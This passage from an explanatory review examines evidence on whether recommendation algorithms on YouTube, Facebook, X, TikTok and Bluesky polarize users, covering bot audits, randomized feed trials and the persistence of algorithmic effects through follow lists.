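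They also tested whether the recommender overreacts to a binge. Earlier work had found that people who watch several far-right videos in quick succession go on to watch more of them, and YouTube's recommendations could have caused this. But after such bursts, the gap between the real users and the bots widened, with the users watching more far-right videos. The bursts predicted later viewing because the users' interests had changed, and the recommendations were slower to change.

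Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that individual preferences mostly determine what people watch, and that recommendations, if anything, moderate it. The claim about recommendations seems well supported for YouTube after 2019. The claim about preferences depends heavily on the formula's definition of "preference", which covers everything the three rules leave out. The recorded user may have arrived through a link on another site or through a subscription. Even if she clicked only on recommendations, choosing the most partisan of the 20 or so offered each time, the subtraction would still count the whole difference as her preference. It also can't show how her tastes formed before the first of the 120 videos.

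The evidence also has more ordinary limits. The bots compressed months of viewing into two or three days, the browsing records exclude phones, and every video received its channel's score.

### How long a far-right history lasts

A second experiment measured *forgetting time*, the number of videos a user must watch after changing her habits before her recommendations look like those of someone who never had the old habits. Each bot copied one of 44 far-right viewers for either 30 or 120 videos, then switched to a centrist viewer's history.

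After about 30 centrist videos, the sidebar's recommendations were indistinguishable from a centrist user's, however long the far-right history was. The homepage's average slant also became roughly neutral after about 30 videos, but a small share of far-right videos kept appearing until the end of the 90-video observation period. A longer far-right history slowed the change on the homepage.

So past viewing influenced YouTube's recommendations in at least two ways, one short-lived and one longer-lasting, and an audit of the sidebar alone would have missed the longer-lasting one. Recommendations became less partisan only when the viewer changed what they watched. Control bots that kept watching far-right videos kept getting recommendations almost as partisan as before.

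Some platforms may take longer to adjust when a user's habits change. In *PersonaAct*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained agents to imitate two real users of short-video apps. They let each app adapt for 400 videos, then reversed the agents' viewing habits so that they lingered on what they had previously skipped. They scored the change in recommended categories from 0 (no change) to 1. For one persona, the score was 0.27 on Bilibili and 0.11 on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. Because the study used only two personas, it is more a demonstration of the method than a ranking of the apps.

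### The amplification paradox

Bots that follow recommendations often reach more extreme material, while people who use the same platforms mostly find it in other ways. In *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems*, Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West (2023) asked why, if the algorithm favours extreme content, it doesn't drive people to watch it.

Their answer is a simulation with 600 users and 600 items in five topics, from Far Left to Far Right. The recommender uses collaborative filtering, which finds the users whose histories most resemble yours and suggests what they consumed. Each item has a utility for each user, a number measuring how much that user would get out of it. Extreme topics have high utility for a few users and very low utility for everyone else.

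In the first simulation, a new user picks at random from the 20 items offered, as a crude audit bot would. Whatever she starts with, the extreme topics take up a growing share of her recommendations. If she starts with one Far Right item, that topic's share rises from about 13% at the first step to about 17% at the twentieth. The topic makes up 12.5% of the catalogue. A likely reason for the rise is that one niche item makes her resemble the few people who consume little else, so the system draws on their histories.

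In the second simulation, the user is more likely to pick items with higher utility for her. Centrists rarely choose extreme items, and the system soon rarely recommends such items to them. Even users who start on the Far Right choose Far Right items no more often than they would if they picked from the whole catalogue without a recommender. Compared with that baseline, the recommender reduces extreme consumption, although the algorithm is the same in both simulations.

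Nothing in the model depends on politics. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues say that the same could happen with Japanese carpentry, because the result depends on how few people want the material. They also call the model something like an existence proof, because one simple mechanism produces both findings with one set of parameters. Users' tastes are fixed, so the model can't show what happens if watching niche videos gives people a taste for them.

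A similar reversal appeared on Twitter. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) describes a 2024 audit of the "Who to Follow" feature in which sock puppets that ignored the recommendations built more homogeneous networks than those that used them.

### Newer audits and other platforms

Recommenders do not necessarily have a moderating effect on every platform or in every year. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) ran 1,120 accounts on X in the 24 days after the 2024 US presidential election. A language model controlled each account and decided what to like or follow based on its assigned persona. X's algorithmic feed contained more toxic, polarizing and right-leaning posts than the chronological feed of followed accounts. It amplified right-leaning posts for both left-leaning and right-leaning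 personas, and suppressed left-leaning posts for right-leaning personas.

*Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (Pecher, Tuna and colleagues, 2026) found that TikTok treated topics very differently in tests run in September 2025 and January 2026. This audit also used a language model to choose what to watch, and the model skipped anything outside an account's assigned interests. In one experiment, accounts that had built up an interest in a single contested topic would also watch cooking videos if TikTok offered them. Over 15 days, the eight accounts interested in climate change saw six climate videos in total, and cooking took over their feeds. The eight interested in US politics saw 5,117 political videos, which made up 60 to 80% of their feeds after the first day or so. These political feeds were narrow in topic, but they didn't become more one-sided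 over time, as they would have in a rabbit hole.

A feed can also be skewed before any feedback begins. For *From institutional journalism to political extremes*, Figeac, Le Merrer and colleagues (2026) sent bots with no history to YouTube's French news section more than 12,000 times between January and April 2022, during the presidential campaign. Among the politicians whose videos YouTube recommended, those from the far left and far right dominated from the first step, and the next four steps increased their lead only slightly. The size of the skew is uncertain because the paper counts about 595,000 recommendations to these politicians but only about 303,000 for the broader category that should contain them. The study also can't separate the effect of ranking from that of supply, since far-left and far-right politicians may have posted more. Still, a study that looked only at the last step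 could easily have blamed feedback for a skew that was already present at the first step.

### Is an agent more like the bot or the user?

None of these studies observed an agent doing a task, so any conclusion about agents has to be inferred. An agent that opens the first search result and accepts its claims handles results much like the bot that always takes the top sidebar video. Real users decline niche material because they don't want it, but this agent has no equivalent reason to decline a page about a fringe theory. The sock-puppet audits, which are a poor guide to people's behavior, may therefore be more informative about agents like this one.

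That isn't necessarily bad. In the counterfactual-bot experiment, following the recommendations made viewing less partisan, because the extra partisanship came from the users. An agent with no lean of its own should end up wherever its search tool tends to send people. That may be mainstream content, but the French news section is a reason to check.

But agents also write their own queries, which makes them similar to Chen and colleagues' subscribers, who had largely chosen what they were shown. When the agent guesses that the database is at fault and searches for slow database queries, it has done most of the selection before the search engine ranks anything. Its k could be well above 1 even with a perfectly neutral search engine. The worrying case is an agent that puts its own guess into the query, as a committed user would, and then accepts the results as uncritically as a bot.

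The language models in the X and TikTok audits were more selective and skipped some posts and videos, but only because the researchers had given them personas or interests to act on. Researchers have to test agents directly to learn whether they reject a bad source when their only instruction is to finish the job. A version of the counterfactual-bot design could help.

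## Whether changing the feed changes attitudes

To test whether a feed changes attitudes, researchers change it for a randomly chosen group of users and later compare their attitudes with those of users whose feed stayed the same. Because the groups are assigned at random, a difference too large to be explained by chance can be attributed to the change in feed.

Trials usually measure affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel toward their own political side and toward the other. Most researchers use a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate each party's voters from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Someone who rates her own side 80 and the other side 35 has a gap of 45 degrees. To compare trials that use different questions, researchers convert effects into standard deviations (SDs). One SD is roughly how far a typical person's score is from the average.

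The opinion equation shows what such a trial can estimate. Suppose it keeps one group's feed less slanted than the other's by a fixed amount, D. The difference between the two groups' average opinions then approaches:

c·D / (a + c)

So the trial measures uptake relative to the pull of the original opinion, not c alone. If opinions settle after moving by a twentieth of D, then c/(a + c) is 0.05, and the feed would have to be more than 20 times as slanted as the user for the loop gain to exceed 1. A trial that ends before opinions have settled will underestimate uptake.

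### Three changes to Facebook in 2020

The largest trials came from a partnership between Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, and outside academics during the 2020 US election. The academics had the final say over the analysis, and Meta could not block publication. Michael Wagner, a professor who observed the collaboration, called the studies rigorous but said that Meta "set the agenda in ways that affected the overall independence" of the researchers (Iyer, 2023, *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*).

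*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial that replaced some users' algorithmic feeds with chronological ones, which show the newest posts first. About 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users took part, according to Princeton University (2023). Those with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms and spent some of that time on TikTok and YouTube instead. On Facebook, the share of uncivil content they saw fell by almost half, but the share from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds. After three months, Guess and colleagues found no significant change in affective polarization, issue polarization or political knowledge.

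Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) tested the echo-chamber theory more directly in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*. For three months, they demoted all posts, political or not, from friends, groups and Pages that shared a user's politics. Among the 23,377 participants, like-minded sources supplied 53.7% of what the control group saw and 36.2% of what the treated group saw. Sources from the other side supplied 20.7% for the control group and 27.9% for the treated group, which made up less than half of the difference. Sources with no clear leaning made up the rest.

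None of the eight attitude measures changed significantly. Seven of the estimates were within 0.03 SD of zero. The eighth, for how consistently people's votes and views of candidates matched their ideology, was 0.056 SD, with bounds of 0.001 and 0.111. Nyhan and colleagues conclude that they can rule out effects of 0.12 SD or more on every measure. The minimum detectable effect for affective polarization was smaller, at 0.019 SD. They also tested subgroups, such as people with extreme views or low digital literacy, and none of the 272 estimates was significant after correction for the number of tests.

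Treated users saw fewer like-minded posts, but they were more likely to comment on or share the ones they did see. They partly counteracted the change this way because the trial altered how the platform selected posts but left users free to choose which ones to engage with.

A third trial removed all reshared posts from people's Facebook feeds for three months. Iyer reports that 193,880 users consented to take part. Without reshares, people saw much less political news, including less from untrustworthy sources, but the share of like-minded content barely changed, from 53.7% to 51.1%. Polarization didn't change measurably, but *Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023) found that participants knew less about the news, though this may not hold for all users.

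Tom Cunningham, an economist who used to work at Facebook and Twitter, puts the effect on affective polarization at less than 0.03 SD in all three trials. In *How Much Has Social Media Affected Polarization?*, he also complains that most discussion has focused on whether the changes "have an effect", when the useful question is how large an effect the trials could have missed.

### The emergency changes to Facebook's ranking

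Meta changed the comparison feed during the chronological trial. After the November election, it made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to Facebook's ranking to reduce the spread of misinformation about voter fraud. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out that Guess and colleagues had not reported these changes.

Bagchi and colleagues used a separate dataset from Meta to estimate that the untrustworthy share of news views fell by around 24% during the period when the changes may have had an effect. That period began on 3 November, so it could cover 51 of the trial's 91 days.

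Guess and colleagues found that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. If the emergency changes cut the algorithmic feed's share by 24% throughout the trial, then without them it would still have been lower than the chronological feed's, but by about 22%. This rough estimate can't settle how much the changes mattered, because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently and the timing and effect of most of the 63 changes aren't public. A surge in false claims after the election could also have hidden part of their effect.

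Guess and colleagues acknowledged in their paper that the results might differ with another ranking algorithm as the comparison. Bagchi and colleagues consider this caveat insufficient because the comparison algorithm changed partway through the trial. They are right that readers could easily have concluded that Facebook's ordinary algorithm protects people from misinformation, even though Facebook was not using its ordinary algorithm for much of the trial.

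The dispute has less bearing on the results about attitudes. Users were still randomly assigned to the chronological feed, and both groups lived through the same election. After three months, polarization did not differ measurably between users with the chronological feed and users with the feed Facebook was actually running. The dispute changes only the description of that second feed. If Facebook's ordinary ranking polarizes people more than the emergency version did, the trial would have understated the benefit of switching it off. Bagchi and colleagues acknowledge that other results in the paper may not replicate for this kind of reason, but they present no evidence about attitudes. The same caution applies to the like-minded trial, which ran on the same dates with algorithmic ranking in both groups.

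### Slanted recommendations on a copy of YouTube

Nyhan and colleagues reduced exposure to like-minded content instead of increasing it, partly for ethical reasons. They note that adding such content could polarize people more than removing it depolarizes them.

In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (PNAS, 2025), Liu and colleagues ran four experiments on a site they built to resemble YouTube. Nearly 9,000 people watched videos for about 23 minutes. Some got balanced recommendations, while others got slanted ones designed to imitate a filter bubble or a rabbit hole. The slanted recommendations had little effect on people's views about policy.

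The researchers say they cannot rule out effects from longer exposure, or on small groups of unusually susceptible people. The second exception is important because seven people accounted for most of the extremist viewing in Chen and colleagues' panel. The experiments are good evidence against the claim that one evening of slanted videos changes an ordinary viewer's politics, but there were always more plausible versions of that claim.

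### Moving hostile posts up and down on X

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024; later version in *Science*, 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues changed participants' exposure to a kind of post instead of a kind of source. They used a language model to check political posts on X for eight features, including partisan animosity, support for partisan violence and opposition to bipartisanship, and counted posts with at least four as hostile. A browser extension then reordered each participant's feed as it loaded.

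The 1,256 participants were Democrats and Republicans whose feeds contained at least 5% political or social content. The study lasted ten days in the summer of 2024. During the first three days, a baseline period with unchanged feeds, hostile posts made up 10.6% of the average feed.

Two trials ran in parallel, each with its own control group. In the first, with 727 people, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feed, which cut exposure to them by 91%. Participants ended up 2.11 degrees warmer toward the other party than the control group did (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06). In the second, with 529 people, the extension added hostile posts that matched the user's politics, which raised exposure by 23%. Participants ended up 2.48 degrees colder toward the other party (interval 0.17 to 4.79 degrees colder).

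These effects look about equal in size and opposite in direction, even though one treatment raised exposure by 23% and the other cut it by 91%. If feelings responded in proportion to exposure, the increase should have had about a quarter of the effect of the cut. The inserted posts may have been unusually potent, since the extension chose them to suit the user's side. The similarity could also be noise, because both intervals run from almost nothing to more than 4 degrees. Piccardi and colleagues have reasonable evidence for the direction of each effect and much weaker evidence for its size.

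Participants also reported their emotions while using the feed. Cutting hostile posts reduced anger by about 5 points out of 100, and adding them raised it by about the same amount. In the follow-up survey after the treatment ended, the differences in emotion were no longer significant, but the difference in warmth still was. Most participants (74%) said they hadn't noticed the extension affecting their experience, so they probably weren't just trying to please the researchers.

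### Five new rankings on three platforms

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, used the same technique on a larger scale. From September 2024 to February 2025, their extension altered the Facebook, X and Reddit feeds of people who used these sites on a desktop computer. They assigned 9,386 people either to a control group or to one of five rankings:

- *Uprank Bridging* raised posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
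- *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* did the same and also lowered insults, moral outrage and similar content.
- *Challenging Stereotypes* replaced political posts with ones that contradicted stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans, such as a prominent liberal expressing skepticism about immigration.
- *Diverse Approval* replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted both parties would find valuable.
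- *Add News* inserted posts from 95 reliable news outlets, up to 15% of the feed.

The main outcome was an index that combined the thermometer with questions about how comfortable people were having friends from each party. Across all five rankings, the index fell by 0.027 SD, with a 95% interval from −0.051 to −0.003 based on the reported standard error. The thermometer gap alone fell by 1.48 degrees, but its interval, from −3.02 to 0.06, includes zero. In the abstract, this "1.5 degree decrease" appears as part of the significant result, although on its own it is significant only at the looser 10% level.

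*Add News* (−0.044 SD) and *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* (−0.042 SD) had individually significant effects. The other three rankings had effects between −0.011 and −0.020 SD. This might mean that lowering hostile posts matters more than raising constructive ones, but the effects of the two bridging rankings were not statistically distinguishable.

The result could be due to chance. Stray and colleagues preregistered ten main outcomes, and polarization was one of three that changed significantly. The change in polarization had a p-value of about 0.02, which would not be significant after the strictest correction for ten tests. Support for partisan violence and empathy with the other side did not change. Only 3,739 people completed the final survey, although dropout rates were similar across groups. But all five estimates are in the same direction, and the extension couldn't alter what people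 saw on their phones, which probably weakened the effect.

Most people had also used an altered feed for only three or four months, rather than "six months," by the final survey of attitudes. The rankings started between early September and late October, and the survey took place in mid-January.

### Engagement ranking on Bluesky

Researchers who work with Facebook or X have to compare their changes with whatever the company is running at the time. Bluesky, a smaller social network, lets outsiders build their own feeds. In *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, a team led by William Brady built three feeds on Bluesky and assigned each of 2,000 Democrats and Republicans to one of them for eight weeks around the 2024 election. The first feed ranked posts by predicted engagement, as the major platforms do. The second was chronological.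 The third, which the team called "diversified extremity", reduced the influence of very frequent posters, filtered out toxicity and promoted constructive posts.

Northwestern University (2026), where Brady works, presented the study as evidence that engagement-based algorithms amplify hostile political content, and it is good evidence of that. Compared with the chronological feed, the engagement feed contained 13 to 17% more toxic content. Posts that were emotional, moralizing or about conflict between groups rose by 5.1% before the election and 23.1% after it.

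The effects on people were less clear. After the election, users of the engagement feed perceived more dislike between the parties, with perceived dislike of the other side about 4.5 points higher. But this is partly a belief about what other people feel. Participants' own political sectarianism rose slightly but not significantly, and their positions on issues didn't become detectably more extreme. The redesigned feed improved users' sense of what their peers consider acceptable but did not significantly reduce animosity.

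The trial was too small to detect effects like those in the other studies. In Nature's *Peer Review File*, a referee warned before the experiment began that effects on attitudes in this field are usually much smaller than the 0.10 SD the original plan could detect. The referee cited an earlier trial with 17,635 people that found effects of 0.03 to 0.06 SD. The final version had somewhat more participants than originally planned, but it was designed to detect an effect of 0.20 SD. It would probably have missed an effect as large as the one Stray and colleagues found.

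Engagement with toxic posts on Bluesky was as concentrated as extremist viewing on YouTube. Only 13.6% of participants ever engaged with a toxic post, and the top 5% accounted for 75% of that engagement.

### The results side by side

| Experiment | People and length | Change to the feed | Effect on attitudes, with 95% interval where available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | About 23,000 on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram; 3 months | Newest posts first | No significant change; on Facebook, below 0.03 SD by Cunningham's estimate |
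| *Reshares on social media amplify political news* | Facebook users, from 193,880 who consented; 3 months | No reshared posts | No significant change; below 0.03 SD by Cunningham's estimate |
| Nyhan and colleagues | 23,377 on Facebook; 3 months | About a third less from like-minded sources | No significant change; effects of 0.12 SD or more ruled out |
| Liu and colleagues | Nearly 9,000 on a copy of YouTube; about 23 minutes | Slanted or balanced recommendations | Little effect on policy views |
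| Piccardi and colleagues, reduced exposure | 727 on X; 7 days of treatment | 91% fewer hostile posts | 2.11 degrees warmer to the other party (0.15 to 4.06) |
| Piccardi and colleagues, increased exposure | 529 on X; 7 days of treatment | 23% more hostile posts | 2.48 degrees colder to the other party (−4.79 to −0.17) |
| Stray and colleagues | 9,386 on Facebook, X and Reddit; 6 months | Five rankings, pooled | Index down 0.027 SD (−0.051 to −0.003); gap down 1.48 degrees (−3.02 to 0.06) |
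| *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* | 2,000 on Bluesky; 8 weeks | Engagement, chronological or redesigned feed | Perceived dislike of the other side up about 4.5 points with the engagement feed; no significant change in own sectarianism |

The degrees in the table don't all measure the same thing. Piccardi and colleagues measured warmth toward the other party, while Stray and colleagues measured the gap between people's warmth toward their own party and toward the other, which also shrinks if people cool toward their own side. Participants in the second study seem to have warmed a little toward the other party and cooled a little toward their own.

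The positive and null results are also more compatible than they seem. An effect of 0.027 SD is within the limit Cunningham gives for the Meta trials. Only the like-minded trial seems to conflict with it, because that trial was sensitive enough to detect an effect of this size on affective polarization. The most likely explanation is that removing like-minded sources has a smaller effect than the changes Stray and colleagues made.

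### Small in SDs, large in years

Stray and colleagues correctly describe their effect as both small and equal to about two and a half years of rising polarization.

The thermometer gap varied widely between people in this study, with an average of about 40 degrees and an SD of 35. A change of 1.48 degrees is therefore about 0.04 SD. A randomly chosen person with an altered feed would have a smaller gap than a randomly chosen person from the control group about 51% of the time, compared with 50% if the feed had no effect.

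The national average has risen by only about 0.6 degrees a year over the last four decades, which is less than 0.02 of that SD. At that rate, a rise of 1.48 degrees takes about two and a half years. Almost any detectable effect will look large next to a single year's rise, because that rise is tiny compared with the differences between people.

The figure in years is no more certain than the one in degrees. Its interval runs from zero to five years of polarization reversed by the rankings. The figure also depends on the measure. Cunningham puts the growth in affective polarization at 1.1 SD over 40 years, or about 0.028 SD a year, and at that rate the index fell by about one year's worth. The two estimates differ partly because the index includes the questions about friends, and partly because an SD can equal a different number of degrees in each survey.

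Stray and colleagues cite a review of other attempts to reduce polarization, mostly one-off sessions, that found an average shift of 5.4 degrees. Changing the feed has a smaller effect, but a platform can apply the change to every user and keep it in place.

If a feedback loop were compounding these shifts, longer trials should show larger effects. The thermometer shift after several months of altered feeds was no larger than the one Piccardi and colleagues found after a week. This is only weak evidence against compounding, since the two teams changed different things and asked different questions. The trials also provide little evidence about whether the shifts last after the feeds return to normal. Nyhan and colleagues and Stray and colleagues surveyed people while the altered feeds were still running, and Piccardi and colleagues surveyed them the day after the study ended.

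### Switching off an algorithm is not the same as removing hostile posts

A chronological feed changes many things at once, and some of the changes may cancel out. In the Facebook trial, it reduced incivility but increased political content and content from untrustworthy sources. It also reduced the share of content from both like-minded sources and the other side. The null result reflects the combined effect of these changes, so it doesn't show that each kind of content is harmless, or what would happen if a platform removed only one kind. A later experiment on X by Gauthier and colleagues, which also switched users between algorithmic and chronological feeds, found no change in affective polarization either, though its results on political opinions were mixed.

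Reducing like-minded content is a more specific treatment, but like-minded content isn't necessarily hostile. A conservative user's photos of a new puppy count as like-minded content for her conservative friends. Removing a third of such content reduced uncivil posts only from 3.15% of views to 2.81%, a drop of about one view a day. Participants in the X study saw an average of 158 posts a day, and about a tenth were hostile at first, so a 91% cut would have removed roughly 15 a day. The two studies used different definitions, but the X study clearly changed exposure to hostility far more.

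The participants also differed in how much political content they saw. It made up 32% of the average feed in the X study, where the researchers had screened out people who saw hardly any, and about 7% of the median Facebook user's feed. Nobody has tried both treatments at full strength on the same people. The Bluesky experiment comes closest, with a chronological feed and a filtered one, but its filter cut emotional, moralizing and group-conflict posts by only 6 or 7% compared with the engagement feed.

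The opinion equation uses a single number, u(t), for everything the feed shows, but these trials suggest that c depends on which property of the feed u(t) describes. Uptake seems to be close to zero over three months for the share of content from one's own side, and is probably small but real for the content's hostility toward the other side. Experiments on agents will also need to separate the properties of what the agent reads. Giving an agent a different search engine changes the quality, order and slant of its reading all at once, so a null result could hide two effects that cancel out. Removing only the pages that support the agent's first guess would test one property at a time.

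## Why null results do not settle the question

The Facebook trials mostly took something away from people who had already used the platform for years, and polarization did not measurably change. One possible reason is that Facebook's algorithm never had much effect on polarization. Another is that it polarized users long before the trials began, and they stayed polarized after the trials removed the cause.

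The second possibility is an example of hysteresis, in which a system's state depends on its history, so removing a cause does not undo its effect. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the language app Duolingo. If researchers made long-time users stop for a week, those users would speak about as well as before, but this would not show that Duolingo teaches nothing.

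In the opinion equation, a loop with a gain below 1 has no hysteresis, meaning that a given feed always leads a given user to the same resting opinion, whatever she saw before. If her old feed comes back, her old opinion does too. A shift can last only if something outside the equation carries over, such as a list of followed accounts that keeps supplying slanted posts.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

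A trial can detect hysteresis only if some participants start without the algorithm. X had such users in 2023, when it offered both a "For you" feed, selected and ordered by its algorithm, and a "Following" feed, which showed posts from followed accounts in chronological order. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments that used this choice, run at the same time and without X's cooperation.

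The researchers recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov, and 4,965 people completed the surveys before and after the experiment. At the start, 76% used the algorithmic feed, which was the default, and 24% used the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned everyone to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks between July and September. About 85% said they did so always or most of the time.

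The effect of switching the algorithm on is the difference in outcomes between people who moved from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one and people who stayed on the chronological feed. The effect of switching it off is the difference between people who moved from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one and people who stayed on the algorithmic feed.

| Answer after seven weeks | Chronological throughout | Chronological, then algorithmic | Algorithmic throughout | Algorithmic, then chronological |
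|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prioritized issues important to Republicans (average share) | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Had no positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |

Switching the algorithm on moved people 0.12 SD in a conservative direction (95% interval 0.04 to 0.21) on an index of all the questions about policy and current news. The estimated effect of switching it off was 0.02 SD in the same direction and was not significant. Neither switch detectably changed affective polarization or partisanship. The estimated effects on an index combining those two measures were −0.004 SD for switching on and 0.002 SD for switching off.

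Three times as many people began on the algorithmic feed as on the other feed, so a smaller sample does not explain why switching the algorithm off had no significant effect. The p-value for switching off (0.453) implies a 95% interval of roughly −0.03 to 0.06 SD, whereas a full reversal would have been −0.12 SD. The trial therefore rules out a full reversal within seven weeks, but not a small one.

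Three of the four groups in the table gave similar answers, and only the people who stayed on the chronological feed throughout answered differently. After seven weeks, users newly exposed to the algorithm resembled those who had been using it from the start. If the algorithm's influence kept compounding, the long-time users should have been further to the right. This evidence is only suggestive, because people had chosen their original feeds, so the two groups may already have differed before the study.

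### What could keep the shift in place

Some participants installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each of their feeds. Conservative posts made up 14.6% of the chronological feed and 17.1% of the algorithmic one, while liberal posts made up about a third of both. The feeds differed more in the kinds of accounts they showed. News organizations accounted for 26.7% of posts in the chronological feed and 11.3% in the algorithmic one, while political activists accounted for 21.5% and 27.3%. Ekaterina Zhuravskaya, one of the researchers, said in an interview for T-invariant's *Social Networks* that separating the effects of these differences would require another experiment in which the researchers controlled the algorithm.

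People who switched to the algorithm also followed a greater number of conservative accounts, particularly conservative activists (up 0.18 SD), but not of liberal accounts. People who switched it off kept following much the same kinds of accounts as those who left it on. Gauthier and colleagues use these findings to explain the asymmetry. Users who find activists through the algorithm and follow them keep seeing their posts in the chronological feed after turning the algorithm off.

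To isolate the contribution of the follows, the researchers compared the content of people's chronological feeds at the end of the study, including the feeds of those who had been using the algorithmic feed. Among people who began on the chronological feed, the share of posts in it from conservative accounts was 9.0 percentage points higher (95% interval 2.6 to 15.5) for those assigned to the algorithm than for those who stayed, an increase of 60%.

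By comparison, changing the setting on a given account alters the conservative share by only about 2.9 points. A user who switched the algorithm on and later off would therefore lose 2.9 of roughly 12 extra points and keep about 9. If opinions moved in proportion to exposure, her shift of 0.12 SD would shrink by only about 0.03, which is at the edge of what the trial could detect. So the follow list could have enough influence to explain the asymmetry. But the 9-point estimate is very uncertain, because only 599 people ran the extension at the end and most of them had probably begun on the algorithmic feed.

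Follow lists change slowly. *The Dynamics of (Not) Unfollowing Misinformation Spreaders* (Ashkinaze, Gilbert and Budak, 2024) tracked about 900,000 followers of some 5,000 Twitter accounts that had shared health misinformation. The followers dropped only 0.52% of these connections a month. At that rate, half would still be in place after 11 years. By contrast, YouTube's sidebar returned to normal after about 30 centrist videos in the forgetting-time experiment.

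Opinions can fade much faster when nothing renews them. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) includes a pilot with 4,423 people who used a chatbot. When social media came up, hidden instructions from the researchers made the chatbot either argue that it benefits mental health or give a balanced account. The one-sided version moved attitudes by 0.17 SD while the instructions were active. The difference was 0.10 SD three weeks after the researchers removed the instructions, and by nine weeks it was 0.03 SD and no longer significant. The effect on one belief lasted longer than the rest. For most of the nine weeks, people who had heard the one-sided case remained less likely, by about 0.1 SD, to think that scientists consider social media harmful.

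### Adding and removing followed accounts

If the accounts people follow keep their opinions stable, changing those accounts should change their opinions. Chmel, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested this in *How social media creators shape mass politics*. From August to December 2024, they encouraged Americans aged 18 to 45 to follow five progressive-minded creators on Instagram, TikTok or YouTube, and offered some of them $20 for each of nine quizzes about the creators' videos. Around the election, the quiz-takers' policy views were about 0.1 SD more liberal than those of people paid to follow non-political creators.

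By January, the differences in attitudes had weakened, although people assigned to the progressive creators had kept watching them after the payments ended and were still more likely to donate to liberal causes. So a shift in opinion can shrink even while people keep following the accounts that caused it, though the end of the campaign could also have weakened it. The new follows didn't noticeably change the political slant of whatever else people watched, whereas in a strong feedback loop, following five progressive accounts would have led people to more of them.

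*Unfollowing hyperpartisan social media influencers durably reduces out-party animosity* reports two field experiments, with 494 and 1,133 people, in which researchers changed X users' follow lists rather than the algorithm, paying them to unfollow highly partisan influencers. Users' feelings toward the other party improved by 23.5% compared with the control group, and the effect lasted at least six months. Since editing the follow list had an effect that turning off the algorithm did not, this suggests that much of the hysteresis comes from the list rather than from lasting changes in the person.

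However, the unfollowing study is an imperfect match for the X feed experiment. It measured feelings toward the other party, which Gauthier and colleagues found unaffected by either switch. Such feelings can change quickly, as Piccardi and colleagues found when they reordered hostile posts for a week. X's algorithm may not have changed the right kind of content enough to affect them.

### Doubts about the asymmetry

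Gauthier and colleagues saw one group acquire new follows under the algorithm and another group keep its existing follows without it. Combining these results is reasonable, but the team never switched the algorithm on and then off again for the same people. T-invariant reports in its headline that the algorithm "irreversibly" shifts views to the right, but in the interview below it, Zhuravskaya says the team cannot claim to know how long the effect lasts.

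The two groups could also be different kinds of people. Everyone who began on the chronological feed had chosen it over the default. They were slightly older, more often white and college-educated, and more likely to use X for serious news. When the researchers reweighted each group to match the other on such characteristics, the asymmetry remained. But they acknowledge that reweighting can't correct for traits they didn't measure, such as a desire for control. Someone who has deliberately avoided an algorithm might react more strongly to it than someone who has never thought about the setting.

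The algorithmic feed was the default, so many chronological users had probably used it at some point. If exposure has lasting effects, it should already have shifted these users, leaving less for the experiment to add. But they may have left the feed too quickly to be affected, or the algorithm may have changed since then, given that Elon Musk had bought the company less than a year before the trial. Without knowing participants' histories on the platform, it is hard to say whether the trial measured the effect of first exposure to the feed or of returning to it.

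Even if the explanation is right, the result is evidence of lasting influence, not of a spiral toward extremes. A loop that amplifies a user's existing lean should move Democrats to the left and Republicans to the right. Here, Republicans and independents moved to the right and Democrats hardly moved. The algorithm raised the conservative share of political posts in Democrats' feeds from 5.4% to 9.3%, but this apparently didn't persuade them. Republicans may well have become more extreme, although the sample was too small for reliable comparisons between parties. In the opinion equation, a constant push in one direction moves the resting point without raising the gain.

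Other researchers were similarly cautious in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026). Celia Díaz Catalán, a political scientist and sociologist, noted that nobody knows whether the effect would grow or fade in the long term. Walter Quattrociocchi, who studies complex systems, thinks the algorithm amplifies whatever content attracts engagement, which in 2023 happened to be conservative. If he is right, the same design could push users to the left in another country.

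### What trials on individuals leave out

Bak-Coleman and colleagues give hysteresis as one of several reasons to distrust trials that assign individuals to different feeds. They argue that social media is a complex system whose overall behaviour can't be worked out by adding up effects on separate people.

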